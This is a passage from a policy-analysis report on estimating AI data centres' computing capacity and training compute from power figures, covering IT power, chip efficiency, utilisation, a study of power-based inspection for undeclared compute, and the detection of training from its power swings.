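The last figure is low because the developer almost certainly meant IT power. Two buildings at 103 MW each come to 206 MW. Oracle, which owns the chips, was similarly ambiguous in April 2026 when it posted that 200 MW was already operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* treats this as IT power, equivalent to about 300 MW for the facility. Reading it as facility power and dividing by 1.4 to get IT power would undercount the chips by nearly 30%.

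Estimates that start from IT power also depend on the assumed overhead. With SemiAnalysis's PUE of 1.35, 103 MW of IT power becomes 139 MW of total facility power, which happens to match the lowest of Epoch AI's six estimates. With the Uptime Institute's PUE of 1.44, it becomes 148 MW.

Counting chillers introduces a different error, because a unit's cooling capacity depends on how the operator runs it. According to manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. In practice, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of other estimates, such as those based on the number of chips, where Epoch AI had them for comparison. Spare chillers would still make the estimate of a building's power too high.

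A substation's capacity shows how much power the grid connection can carry, which may be more than the site draws if it includes room for growth, or less if on-site generators supply part of the power. Epoch AI considers Abilene's 200 MW substation enough for the first two buildings, although they could draw 147 MW each, or 294 MW together. The gas turbines beside them may supply the other 94 MW.

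Epoch AI's choice of 147 MW from this range affects the chip count. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 139 MW per building would imply about 47,500 chips, and 190 MW would imply about 65,000. The developer disclosed 50,000.

Timing was a larger source of error at Abilene than the choice of method. The developer started construction on the last six of eight buildings in March 2025 and expected them to be in use by mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's timeline, one building was operating at the end of September 2025, two by late December, four from about May 2026 and six by September. Someone who treated the campus as a 1.2 GW site in January 2026 would have overstated its computing capacity fourfold.

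Epoch AI was also too early. Before Oracle's April post, it had estimated that four buildings were operating by the start of that month, when only two were. The current estimate of 824 MW of IT power includes two buildings for which Oracle had given no start date. Epoch AI extrapolated their November start date from the progress of an earlier building.

### Rated and measured server power

A server can be fully occupied and still use less than its rated power. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, tested this at Brookhaven National Laboratory on a server with eight H100 chips and a rating of 10.2 kilowatts. They trained the image classifier ResNet and adapted a language model, Llama2-13b, to answer questions about pictures. For comparison, they ran a stress test designed to push the H100s, ordinary processors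 and memory as hard as possible. They recorded the server's power draw once a minute.

| Workload | Median power (kW) | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 18% |
| ResNet, 512 images at a time | 4.68 | 46% |
| ResNet, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 | 61% |
| Llama2-13b | 7.92 | 78% |
| Stress test | 8.43 | 83% |

The Llama language model run never drew more than 8.42 kW, and the stress test peaked at 8.48 kW. The AI chips were busy 93% of the time during the Llama run, so a lack of work doesn't explain why the draw stayed below the rating. The rating seems to have been higher than this server needed.

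When servers draw less than their rated power, an outsider who estimates the number of chips from a site's actual draw will undercount them. A site with 100 MW of rated IT power for H100 servers has about 68,800 chips. If its servers drew 7.92 kW each and the rest of the IT equipment drew its full rating, the total would be about 80 MW. For 80 MW, the conversion formula gives about 55,000 chips, which is 20% too few.

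The ResNet results show that power draw can be a poor guide to computing speed. In both runs the researchers passed the same images through the same model 200 times, so the amount of useful computation was about the same. Training took 1,605 minutes and 123 kilowatt-hours with small batches, and 315 minutes and 30 kilowatt-hours with large ones. The faster run drew a third more power but worked five times as fast. A frontier developer has strong reasons to avoid such inefficient settings, but an observer could not detect them from a power meter.

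These measurements came from one server with one cooling system, training models far smaller than those at the frontier. Liquid cooling could reduce fan power, which might change the gap between rated and actual draw. A follow-up study, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025), added measurements from a second operator and from training across several servers. Training on several servers produced the highest momentary peak per server, but for the most demanding workloads the average was consistent with the single-server results. The highest average was 7.79 kW, or 76% of the rating. Power rose and fell in a square-wave pattern when larger models were training, so a meter that reports only long averages would miss the peaks.

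Averages for whole sites are lower still, since few sites train at full speed all the time. Guidi and colleagues assumed that the 403 US hyperscale data centres they studied drew an average of 58% of facility capacity, with alternatives from 48% to 70%. They based the central value on a power-flow model and a check against PUE, not on meter readings, and could not separate AI sites from ordinary cloud ones. The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, or about 16 GW in total, so the central value implies a combined average draw of a little over 9 GW.

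### More chips than the rating allows

An operator who knows that servers draw less than their rated power can install more of them than the nameplate figures would allow. This practice, called oversubscription, makes an outsider's chip count too low. In Latif and colleagues' laboratory at Brookhaven, each rack has a 70 kW supply and five servers rated at 51 kW in total, which leaves a margin of about 27%. They concluded that a sixth server would fit without reducing the intended margin. Six servers at the measured maximum of 8.48 kW each would need 50.9 kW, so the rack could hold 20% more chips than planned.

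Operators can go further with power capping, which uses software to limit how much power each chip draws. If every server were capped at 70% of its rated power, the same supply could run 43% more servers. Demanding work would run more slowly on each chip, so total computing speed would rise by less than 43%. The extra chips would not show up in utility meter readings, because the site would still draw no more than its design capacity.

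Cost limits how attractive this is. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the buildings, land and utility works. Fitting 20% more servers into existing buildings without slowing them would avoid about $2.4 billion of construction per gigawatt. A strict power cap makes less sense because it slows the servers, which are the most expensive part of the site. An operator might still accept a cap if it already had the chips and could not get more power.

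At their full ratings, the 50,000 chips in an Abilene building would need almost exactly the building's reported IT power, so there is no sign of oversubscription. If the operator had used the headroom that Latif and colleagues found in H100 servers, the building could hold about 60,000 chips. But both Abilene figures come from the developer's plans, and the H100 result may not apply to GB200 servers, so this is weak evidence about what the operator installed.

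### Which figure to use

The design IT power of the buildings already in operation is the best basis for estimating a site's computing capacity. It matches the equipment ratings in the conversion formula, and leaving out unfinished buildings avoids the largest error found at Abilene. The table gives the approximate error from using another figure, excluding any error from confusing IT power with facility power.

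| Figure used instead | Error in estimated computing capacity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Request with only an officer letter | 3.6 times too high | ERCOT's discounts for data centres |
| Contracted capacity | About 2 times too high | Texas data centres, February 2025 |
| Design capacity of the whole campus | 4 times too high in January 2026, 1.3 times in September | Stargate Abilene |
| Backup-generator capacity | No reliable factor | Varies by site |
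| Peak draw | About 1.2 times too low | One H100 server during training |
| Average draw | 1.4 to 2.1 times too low | Modelled range for US hyperscale sites |

The first two factors measure how far actual draw falls short. Because chips also draw less than their ratings, these factors probably overstate the error in the number of chips. Oversubscription would make the recommended figure too low, by about 20% if an operator used all the headroom measured at Brookhaven.

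Peak draw is the most useful check on a developer's claims. It slightly understates capacity, but an analyst can correct for that, and a high reading shows that the equipment is installed and running. Average draw is a poor measure of capacity, but multiplying it by time gives the energy used, which is closer to what is needed to apply a threshold set in total FLOP. Converting that energy into operations requires an estimate of how many operations the chips perform per joule.

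## Operations per joule across chips and number formats

A joule of electricity powers more operations on a new chip than on an old one, and more in 8-bit formats than in 16-bit formats. It also powers more operations when most of the numbers are zeros. Estimating a training run's operations from its energy use alone therefore requires assumptions about the chip, the number format and the share of numbers that are zero.

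### Chip generations

A chip's data sheet lists its peak speed and its rated power. Dividing speed by power gives FLOP/s per watt, which is the same as operations per joule. Dividing power by speed gives the energy per operation, usually in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A chip with a peak of one trillion FLOP/s per watt uses one picojoule per operation.

The table uses specifications for 16-bit arithmetic compiled in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The GB200 row instead uses the speed and power that Epoch AI assigns to each B200 chip in a GB200 server.

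| Chip | Release year | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Rated power (W) | Trillion FLOP/s per watt | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| B200 in a GB200 server | 2024 | about 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.09 | 0.48 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 0.48 |
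| Huawei Ascend 910A | 2019 | 256 | 310 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 700 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Blablová and Rahman give the Ascend 910C's efficiency as 1.14 trillion FLOP/s per watt, which doesn't match the speed and power they list. The chip is less efficient than an H100 whether we use that figure or divide the listed speed by the listed power.

Epoch AI's estimate that leading chips become 40% more efficient each year comes from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which also gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which implies growth of only 29% a year. Nvidia's main chips fit the slower rate, with efficiency rising 2.9-fold in the four years from the A100 to the B200, or 30% a year. The 40% trend also covers other makers,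 and the most efficient chip in Epoch AI's data in October 2024 was Meta's MTIA. Over five years, efficiency would rise 5.4-fold at 40% a year but 3.7-fold at 30%, so an analyst who projects from old chips should check which rate fits the owner's hardware.

The trend among leading chips can also poorly predict the efficiency of any one chip. Nvidia's B300 is no more efficient in 16-bit arithmetic than its predecessor, the B200. Huawei's Ascend 910A was slightly more efficient than the A100, which came out a year later, but five years after the 910A, the 910C was only 30% more efficient than it, a gain of about 5% a year. Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck on 5–7 nm-class manufacturing processes, which are older and fit fewer transistors into the same area.

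Comparisons based on data sheets assume that chips reach similar shares of their peak speeds. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) plots announced peak speed against announced peak power for many kinds of commercial AI chips. *MLPerf Power* (2024), which presents a method for measuring efficiency, explains that real workloads complicate such comparisons because some need a lot of memory traffic and others spend much of their time on communication between chips.

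Estimates of the Ascend 910C's efficiency depend on whether its performance is measured against the H100's peak or against what the H100 achieves in practice. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which H100s reached 700 to 750 trillion FLOP/s on large matrix multiplications, about 70% to 75% of their peak. They also cite tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that put the 910C at about 60% of the H100's performance. They take this to mean 60% of the H100's peak, or 593 trillion FLOP/s. If DeepSeek meant 60% of what an H100 achieves in practice, the figure would be closer to 435 trillion. Both chips are rated at 700 watts, so the H100 would be 1.2 times as efficient as the 910C on Blablová and Rahman's reading and 1.7 times as efficient on the other.

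A chip's data sheet also leaves out efficiency gains in the rest of the server. In 8-bit arithmetic, a B200 in a GB200 server performs 1.48 times as many operations per watt of chip power as an H100. The ratio rises to about 1.76 per watt of IT power because the GB200 has lower server overhead.

### Google Omaha and Huawei Horinger

Differences in efficiency add up across a whole site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* covers a Google data centre in Nebraska with several generations of the company's TPU chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. The last column of the table below uses Epoch AI's estimates to calculate the IT energy needed for 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, assuming that the run achieves 40% of peak speed and the equipment draws its rated power.

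| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Energy for 10²⁶ operations (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 | 42 |
| Omaha, projected for mid-2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 | 15 |
| Horinger, 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | 476 | 74 |
| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 351 | 141,000 | 402 | 87 |

Omaha has 1.4 times the IT power of Horinger but almost 2.5 times the computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that the difference in capacity per megawatt will grow from 1.8-fold to 5.7-fold by 2028. Comparing the two sites by power alone would make them seem much closer in capability than they are.

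The same problem affects comparisons with the largest American sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Using the higher estimate for Colossus 2 given earlier, the share is 5.5%, but Horinger has almost 14% of Colossus 2's IT power.

A site average can hide large differences between buildings. Epoch AI assigns each of Omaha's five existing or expected buildings 79 MW of IT power but very different amounts of computing capacity.

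| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 506 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 608 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,405 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,848 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,076 |

At the same power and the same share of peak speed, a training run in building 3 would perform almost three times as many operations as one in building 1, but the utility's meter wouldn't show which building the developer had used.

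Buildings 4 and 5 are much less certain. Their construction hadn't started by mid-May 2026, and Epoch AI expects them because Google has cleared enough land. The projection also depends on chips improving rapidly. Between buildings 3 and 5, capacity per megawatt rises 3.6-fold in about two years, or 86% a year. If it rose 40% a year instead, the whole site would have the same IT power but about 610,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, a third less than Epoch AI projects.

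Computing capacity per megawatt at Horinger is likely to fall. Epoch AI expects the next large building to use Huawei's Ascend 950DT and to add 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 MW, or 274 per megawatt. On these estimates, the newer chip would do fewer 8-bit operations per watt of IT power than the chips already at the site. The estimates assume, among other things, that the buildings hold about 76% of the chips they have room for, which is the reported average for racks in the area.

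### Energy per operation

The data sheet gives one figure for a chip's efficiency in each number format. In practice, the energy per operation varies with the work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, study this variation with a simple equation for a chip's power:

power = energy per operation × operation rate + overhead

A chip's overhead is the power it uses whether or not it is calculating, for example through current that leaks across its transistors. If a chip performs 200 trillion operations per second at one picojoule each, the operations take 200 watts. With 80 watts of overhead, the chip draws 280 watts. An observer who knew the overhead and the energy per operation could calculate the operation rate from that total. The total alone isn't enough, because fewer operations that each use more energy could draw the same power.

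An operation uses energy because it switches bits in the chip's circuits between 0 and 1, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny part of the circuit. Kimpson and colleagues write the energy per operation as α × (C ÷ N) × V², where N is the number of operations completed in each clock cycle and V is the supply voltage. C is the total capacitance of the circuits, or how much charge they hold at a given voltage, and α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in each cycle.

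Clock speed doesn't appear in this formula. Doubling it makes the circuits switch twice as often but also complete twice as many operations, so each operation uses the same energy. However, a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which increases the energy per operation.

To measure the variation, Kimpson and colleagues had an Nvidia A100 multiply 2,048-by-2,048 matrices. Multiplying two matrices of this size takes about 17 billion operations. They repeated the multiplication for about 1.5 seconds at a time and divided the energy used by the number of operations. They tested 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use.

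On the same chip, the most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, about 25 times as much. The table shows the effect of each factor with the others held fixed.

| Factor | Range | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating-point numbers | 13.5-fold |
| Data values | All zeros to patterns that make the most bits switch | 1.88-fold |
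| Memory traffic | Data kept in the chip's cache or fetched from its main memory | 1.04-fold |
| Voltage | About 10% either side of normal | About 1.5-fold (assumed) |

Number format has the largest effect, because longer numbers need wider circuits and the chip completes fewer operations per clock cycle. The A100's peak speed is 624 trillion operations per second with 8-bit integers, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 19.5 trillion with 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose circuits. Frontier developers have little reason to do most of their training at 32 bits, so the full 25-fold range overstates the uncertainty about a frontier run. With 16-bit numbers alone, the range was twofold, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.

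Shorter number formats are unlikely to keep improving efficiency for much longer. Epoch AI estimates that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but common AI formats are already down to 8 or 4 bits and can't shrink much further. An observer still needs to know which format a developer uses, because switching from 8 to 4 bits could roughly double the number of operations for the same energy.

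The energy used per operation depends on the data values, because varied data makes many bits switch while repeatedly multiplying by zero leaves most unchanged. Random numbers and data resembling a normal AI workload use nearly as much energy as patterns designed to maximise switching. Ordinary training is therefore likely to be near the upper end of the 16-bit range, where an operation uses up to 1.7 times the 1.28 picojoules implied by the A100's data sheet.

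Memory traffic had almost no effect in this test. Fetching a number from a chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory close to the circuits that use it, but matrix multiplication uses each number many times, which spreads that energy over many operations. But some parts of AI models fetch more data for each calculation, and these could use considerably more energy per operation.

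The effect of voltage is an estimate from physics. Energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, so raising the voltage from 10% below normal to 10% above multiplies the energy by (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't test this because the computing service they used didn't let them set the chip's clock speed.

Their count can also differ from a developer's. They counted every operation the chip executed, since each one uses energy. A developer who estimates training compute from a model's architecture may count only the operations that the training algorithm requires. Developers sometimes calculate the same intermediate results twice to save memory, and the repeated work adds to the electricity use but not to that estimate.

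### What a power reading can't exclude

Kimpson and colleagues use these measurements to estimate how well an inspector could detect undeclared computation by comparing the work an operator declares with the machine's energy use. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place. They then calculate the largest amount of undeclared computation consistent with the reading, as a fraction of the machine's peak capacity in the declared number format. A result of 1 means that a whole machine's worth of computation could have gone undeclared.

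Energy use sets one limit on undeclared operations. If the operator declares 16-bit work, the inspector has to accept any reading consistent with up to 2.19 picojoules per operation, though the declared work may have used only 1.10. The difference of 1.09 picojoules is enough for about two undeclared operations at 0.51 picojoules each, the lowest figure in the experiments. Uncertainty about the overhead allows for a few more. The A100 drew from 63 to 96 watts between calculations, depending on how recently it had been working. With an allowance for meter error, this leaves 41 watts unexplained, enough for undeclared operations equal to 26% of the machine's 16-bit capacity.

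If h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, the limit from energy is about 2.14h + 0.26. More declared work makes this limit looser.

Time also limits the undeclared work, which has to fit into the share of capacity that the declared work leaves free, 1 − h. The A100 performs 8-bit integer operations at twice the 16-bit speed, so if the undeclared work uses them, the limit is 2(1 − h).

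Both limits apply, so the bound is whichever is smaller. It peaks at 1.16 where the two are equal, at h = 0.42. It can exceed 1 because the undeclared operations are 8-bit, while the machine's capacity is counted in 16-bit operations. If the inspector also knew that any undeclared work used 16-bit numbers, the bound would fall to 0.66.

Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of peak speed, close to the value of h at which the bound is highest. The bound may overstate how much undeclared work these runs could hide, because the formula treats the remaining capacity as available, while chips in a real run may be waiting for data and unable to do much else. It also assumes that the declared work, the undeclared work and the overhead all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which may be impossible on a real machine. In a test, the researchers hid computation equal to 0.41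 of the machine's capacity from the power meter. The worst case for an A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 if the inspector has only the meter and a check on the number format.

Further conditions can lower the upper figure. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition | Upper bound on undeclared computation |
|---|---|
| The inspector has an accurate power reading and has checked the declared number format | 1.16 |
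| The inspector reruns the declared work on separate hardware, knows the original chip's clock speed and memory use, and finds its energy per operation to within about 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work costs at least as much energy per operation as two language-model workloads that the researchers tested | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not one that has been idle | 0.059 |

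Rerunning the work on separate hardware helps because the inspector no longer has to allow for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. But no inspector can currently verify the original chip's clock speed, and without that check the voltage remains uncertain and the bound stays at about 1. A trusted reading from the chip, a fixed clock speed or an antenna near the rack might make the check possible in future. The separate hardware also has to closely match the operator's. Three other A100s gave results within 2% to 3% of the original, but chips from different makers might differ by 0.2 picojoules, which would raise the bound from 0.34 to 0.54.

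The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the undeclared work, not from a better measurement. The lowest energy use, 0.51 picojoules per operation, was for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues also ran part of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, on real text in two configurations and found that it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the same unexplained energy allows only a fifth as many operations. They don't claim that all useful work uses this much energy, so an inspector who relied on 0.071 or 0.059 would need separate evidence that work using less energy per operation was irrelevant.

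Even a bound of 0.059 can matter for a large cluster. As an illustration, suppose the bounds for one A100 applied to the 25,000 that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4. In 90 days, those chips could perform at most about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. A bound of 1.16 would allow about 7 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations, seven times the European threshold, and a bound of 0.059 would allow about 3.6 × 10²⁴, a little over a third of it.

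Kimpson and colleagues offer no such result for a whole facility. An operator can divide work among thousands of chips in many ways, and the chips share power and cooling equipment. The experiments covered only one chip model, Nvidia's A100, and relied on its internal energy counter, although the proposed inspection would use a separate meter on the power supply. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter, so the researchers used a 5% margin from documentation for older chips. An external meter would also record cooling and electrical losses, which would make the overhead harder to determine.

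The bound uses only the total energy over a period. An inspector might learn more from a detailed record of how power rises and falls, particularly about the type of work, but the study doesn't test this. The bound also doesn't measure the error in Epoch AI's estimates, because those are estimates of a site's computing capacity, while the bound concerns how much work a known machine did when its operator may be dishonest.

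### Bitcoin: from computation to power

Bitcoin presents the opposite problem. Its miners compete to add entries to a public ledger by repeating a fixed calculation called a hash. Anyone can estimate the total number of hashes per second from the ledger, but no public meter records the miners' total electricity use, so researchers have to estimate power from the computation.

The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index gives a lower and an upper bound on the Bitcoin network's power draw. The lower bound assumes every miner uses the most efficient machine on the market. The upper bound assumes every miner uses the least efficient machine that still earns more than its electricity costs. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose these machines use 15 and 30 joules per trillion hashes. A network performing 10²¹ hashes per second would then draw between 15 and 30 GW. The index also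 gives a best guess between its bounds, based on a mix of profitable machines.

An analyst who knows only that a data centre has 100 MW of IT power would estimate about 48,000 H100-equivalents using Horinger's current efficiency, or about 140,000 using that of Omaha's third building. This threefold range reflects only differences in equipment. If the analyst also doesn't know whether the chips run 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, the range of possible operation rates is about sixfold, even if every chip achieves the same share of its peak speed.

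The Bitcoin estimate is easier because all miners perform the same calculation, so researchers don't have to allow for different number formats or types of work. Electricity costs also push inefficient machines out of the market, which limits the upper bound. But AI companies can keep older chips running as long as customers will pay for the results, and a government may accept high electricity costs to use chips made in its own country.

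## How much of a site's computing goes into one training run

Even a perfect count of a site's chips gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run. Hardware failures interrupt the run, and the developer has to repeat some of the work. Some of the site's chips may also be running other jobs.

Besides utilisation, the conversion formula must include the share of time that goes to useful work and the share of the site's chips that the run occupies. For example, with 40% utilisation, 90% useful time and one third of the chips, the run would perform 12% of the operations the site could theoretically perform in that time.

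### Slow chips and lost time

One of the fullest public accounts of a large training run is for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) reported that the H100 chips used for training reached 43% of their peak 16-bit speed in a group of 8,192 and 41% in a group of 16,384. The figure fell to 38% when the model trained on much longer texts.

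Meta reported 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip when training Llama 4 Behemoth, a 2025 model, on about 32,000 chips with 8-bit arithmetic. That is 39% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed but only 20% of its 8-bit peak. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubled the peak speed, but the achieved speed was about the same as in the Llama 3.1 run.

A training run can also slow down partway through, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites measurements in which overheating chips, busy processors and congested network links cut a run's speed by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours.

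Failures interrupt training often but take up a small share of its time. In one 54-day stretch of the Llama 3.1 run, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, or about one unexpected stop every three hours. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Microsoft's Ricardo Bianchini, speaking at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), explained that after a failure, a developer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and resumes from there. Any work done since that copy was saved must be repeated, so the metered electricity includes both the lost work and its repetition.

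### Testing the conversion on published runs

If a developer publishes a run's chip-hours, anyone can use them to predict its training compute and compare the prediction with the actual figure. The table makes this comparison for four models, assuming that the chips averaged 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The actual figure comes from a standard rule that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only those active parameters.

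| Model | Chip-hours (millions) | Predicted FLOP | Actual FLOP | Predicted ÷ actual | Actual share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 30.8 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.66 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 2.38 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 | 26% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 8.8 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 | 20% |

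The chip-hours for the two Llama models come from Meta's model cards, and those for DeepSeek-V3 come from DeepSeek's technical report. Apertus is a Swiss public project. Its developers estimated that training would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions and other overheads.

All four predictions are too high. The last column averages over the whole run, so it reflects lost time as well as slow calculation, and its lowest values are well below the 30% to 50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical. The choice of number format could make the error larger. DeepSeek did most of its training in 8-bit arithmetic, and an analyst who therefore assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would have overestimated the training compute 2.3-fold.

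These comparisons start from chip-hours, so they test only the later steps of the conversion. Meta has published enough about one site to test the step from power to chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a data centre with about 83,000 GB200 chips and a power budget of 150 MW, apparently of IT power. Epoch AI's standard factors allow 2,090 watts of IT power per chip, which would give about 72,000 chips.

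Meta fitted in more chips by planning for each to draw at most 960 watts instead of 1,200, and by allocating 8% more IT power than the nominal budget. It expected the lower limit to slow each chip by about 4%. An outsider using the standard factors would therefore have underestimated the site's computing capacity by about 10%. After measuring what the racks drew, Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts.

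Apertus provides a rough test of estimating training compute from energy use. Its developers assumed that each module, which combines an AI chip with an ordinary processor, would draw an average of 560 watts, and they estimated that the run would use 5 gigawatt-hours. That comes to 2.9 picojoules per operation. The H100's data sheet implies 0.71 picojoules, so an analyst who divided the energy by that figure would have overestimated the training compute fourfold.

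None of these runs is close to the frontier of 2026. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, used about a thirteenth of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Grok 4 can't be used to test the conversion because its figure is an outside estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't usually publish the chips, time and operations behind their leading models, so there is little data to check the conversion against at the scale where regulators would most want to use it.

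### Experiments, customers and other tenants

Utilisation and failure rates are technical quantities that tend to stay within a limited range. But the share of a site's computing that one run uses depends on business decisions, and can be anything from almost nothing to all of it.

Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models. That leaves less than $2.5 billion, or 36% of the total, for the final training runs of several released models combined. These are shares of spending, not electricity, but they are broadly consistent with Epoch AI and EPRI's estimate of an equal three-way split of power across the industry.

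The split also changes over time. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI had found that it could greatly improve a smaller model by training it further after the initial stage. By OpenAI's own figures, its computing capacity roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so an analyst who assumed that its main training run had grown with its power capacity would probably have got the direction of change wrong.

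A given training run takes up a smaller share of a site as sites grow. The full Abilene site, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of Grok 4's training in about a week. The same run spread over 90 days would use 8% of the site. Epoch AI expected the largest training run two years after Grok 4 to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and expected Microsoft's planned Fairwater site to have about twice that many, so even that run could leave half the site free for other work.

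The company that rents out the chips knows, at least roughly, who uses that remaining capacity. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that a cloud provider's billing records already list the hardware each customer requested and the hours they used it. These records are hard for customers to falsify, and a regulator could use them to get the chip-hours in the table above without inferring them from electricity use.

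The earlier example of a site with 100 MW of H100s shows how much the missing fractions matter. At peak 16-bit speed, the site could perform 5.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If its largest run used between a third and all of the chips, and averaged 20% to 35% of peak speed, it would use between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That whole range is above the European threshold of 10²⁵, but a threshold of 10²⁶ would fall in the middle of it.

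### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, a newer kind of training, makes it harder even to define the split between training and inference. The model generates many answers to a problem, and a program or another model scores them. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is part of training, but it is the same kind of calculation as inference.

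Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. It can account for a much larger share of the chip-hours, because chips tend to use less of their peak speed when generating text. If they reach 10% of peak while generating and 40% while training, generation would take 57% of the chip-hours, and more if the developer discarded some answers without training on them.

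A model may write the same text for a customer or for its own training, so the chips and electricity used don't determine how to classify the text written for training. An estimate of how a site divides its computing between training and inference therefore depends on which of the two the analyst counts that work as.

### Why training makes power swing

The estimates so far have treated a site's power draw as a single number. Measuring how it changes from second to second can provide more information, because power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern during large training runs.

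In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, each group of chips works on its own part of the data. The groups then share the changes they have calculated for the model's parameters, and none can start the next step until this exchange is complete. Power draw is high while the chips calculate and low while they communicate. A step typically takes about a second, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls in unison about once a second.

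According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to absorb these swings, an H100's draw falls by 80% almost instantly when communication starts. If 50,000 H100s running at their full 700 watts did this together, the site's load would drop by 28 MW within milliseconds. The swing at a real site may be smaller. Kimpson and colleagues use a simulation that assumes a drop of about 30%, based on published measurements. At Meta, the peaks of different chips and racks were a few milliseconds apart, which smoothed the total slightly.

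When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, which had no other chips to exchange results with, its power draw varied by only about 0.4% with each step. Deep swings in power are therefore a sign of many chips working on one job, which is the kind of work that compute thresholds are meant to cover.

Inference has no such shared rhythm in normal use, because customers' requests arrive at different times and vary in length. Bianchini added that inference draws much less power than training because it keeps the chips less busy.

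### Recognising training from the outside

Several groups have built classifiers, programs that sort computing jobs by type using hardware measurements. Heim and colleagues report an often-cited accuracy of 95% from earlier research on the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains technical records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at an academic computing centre.

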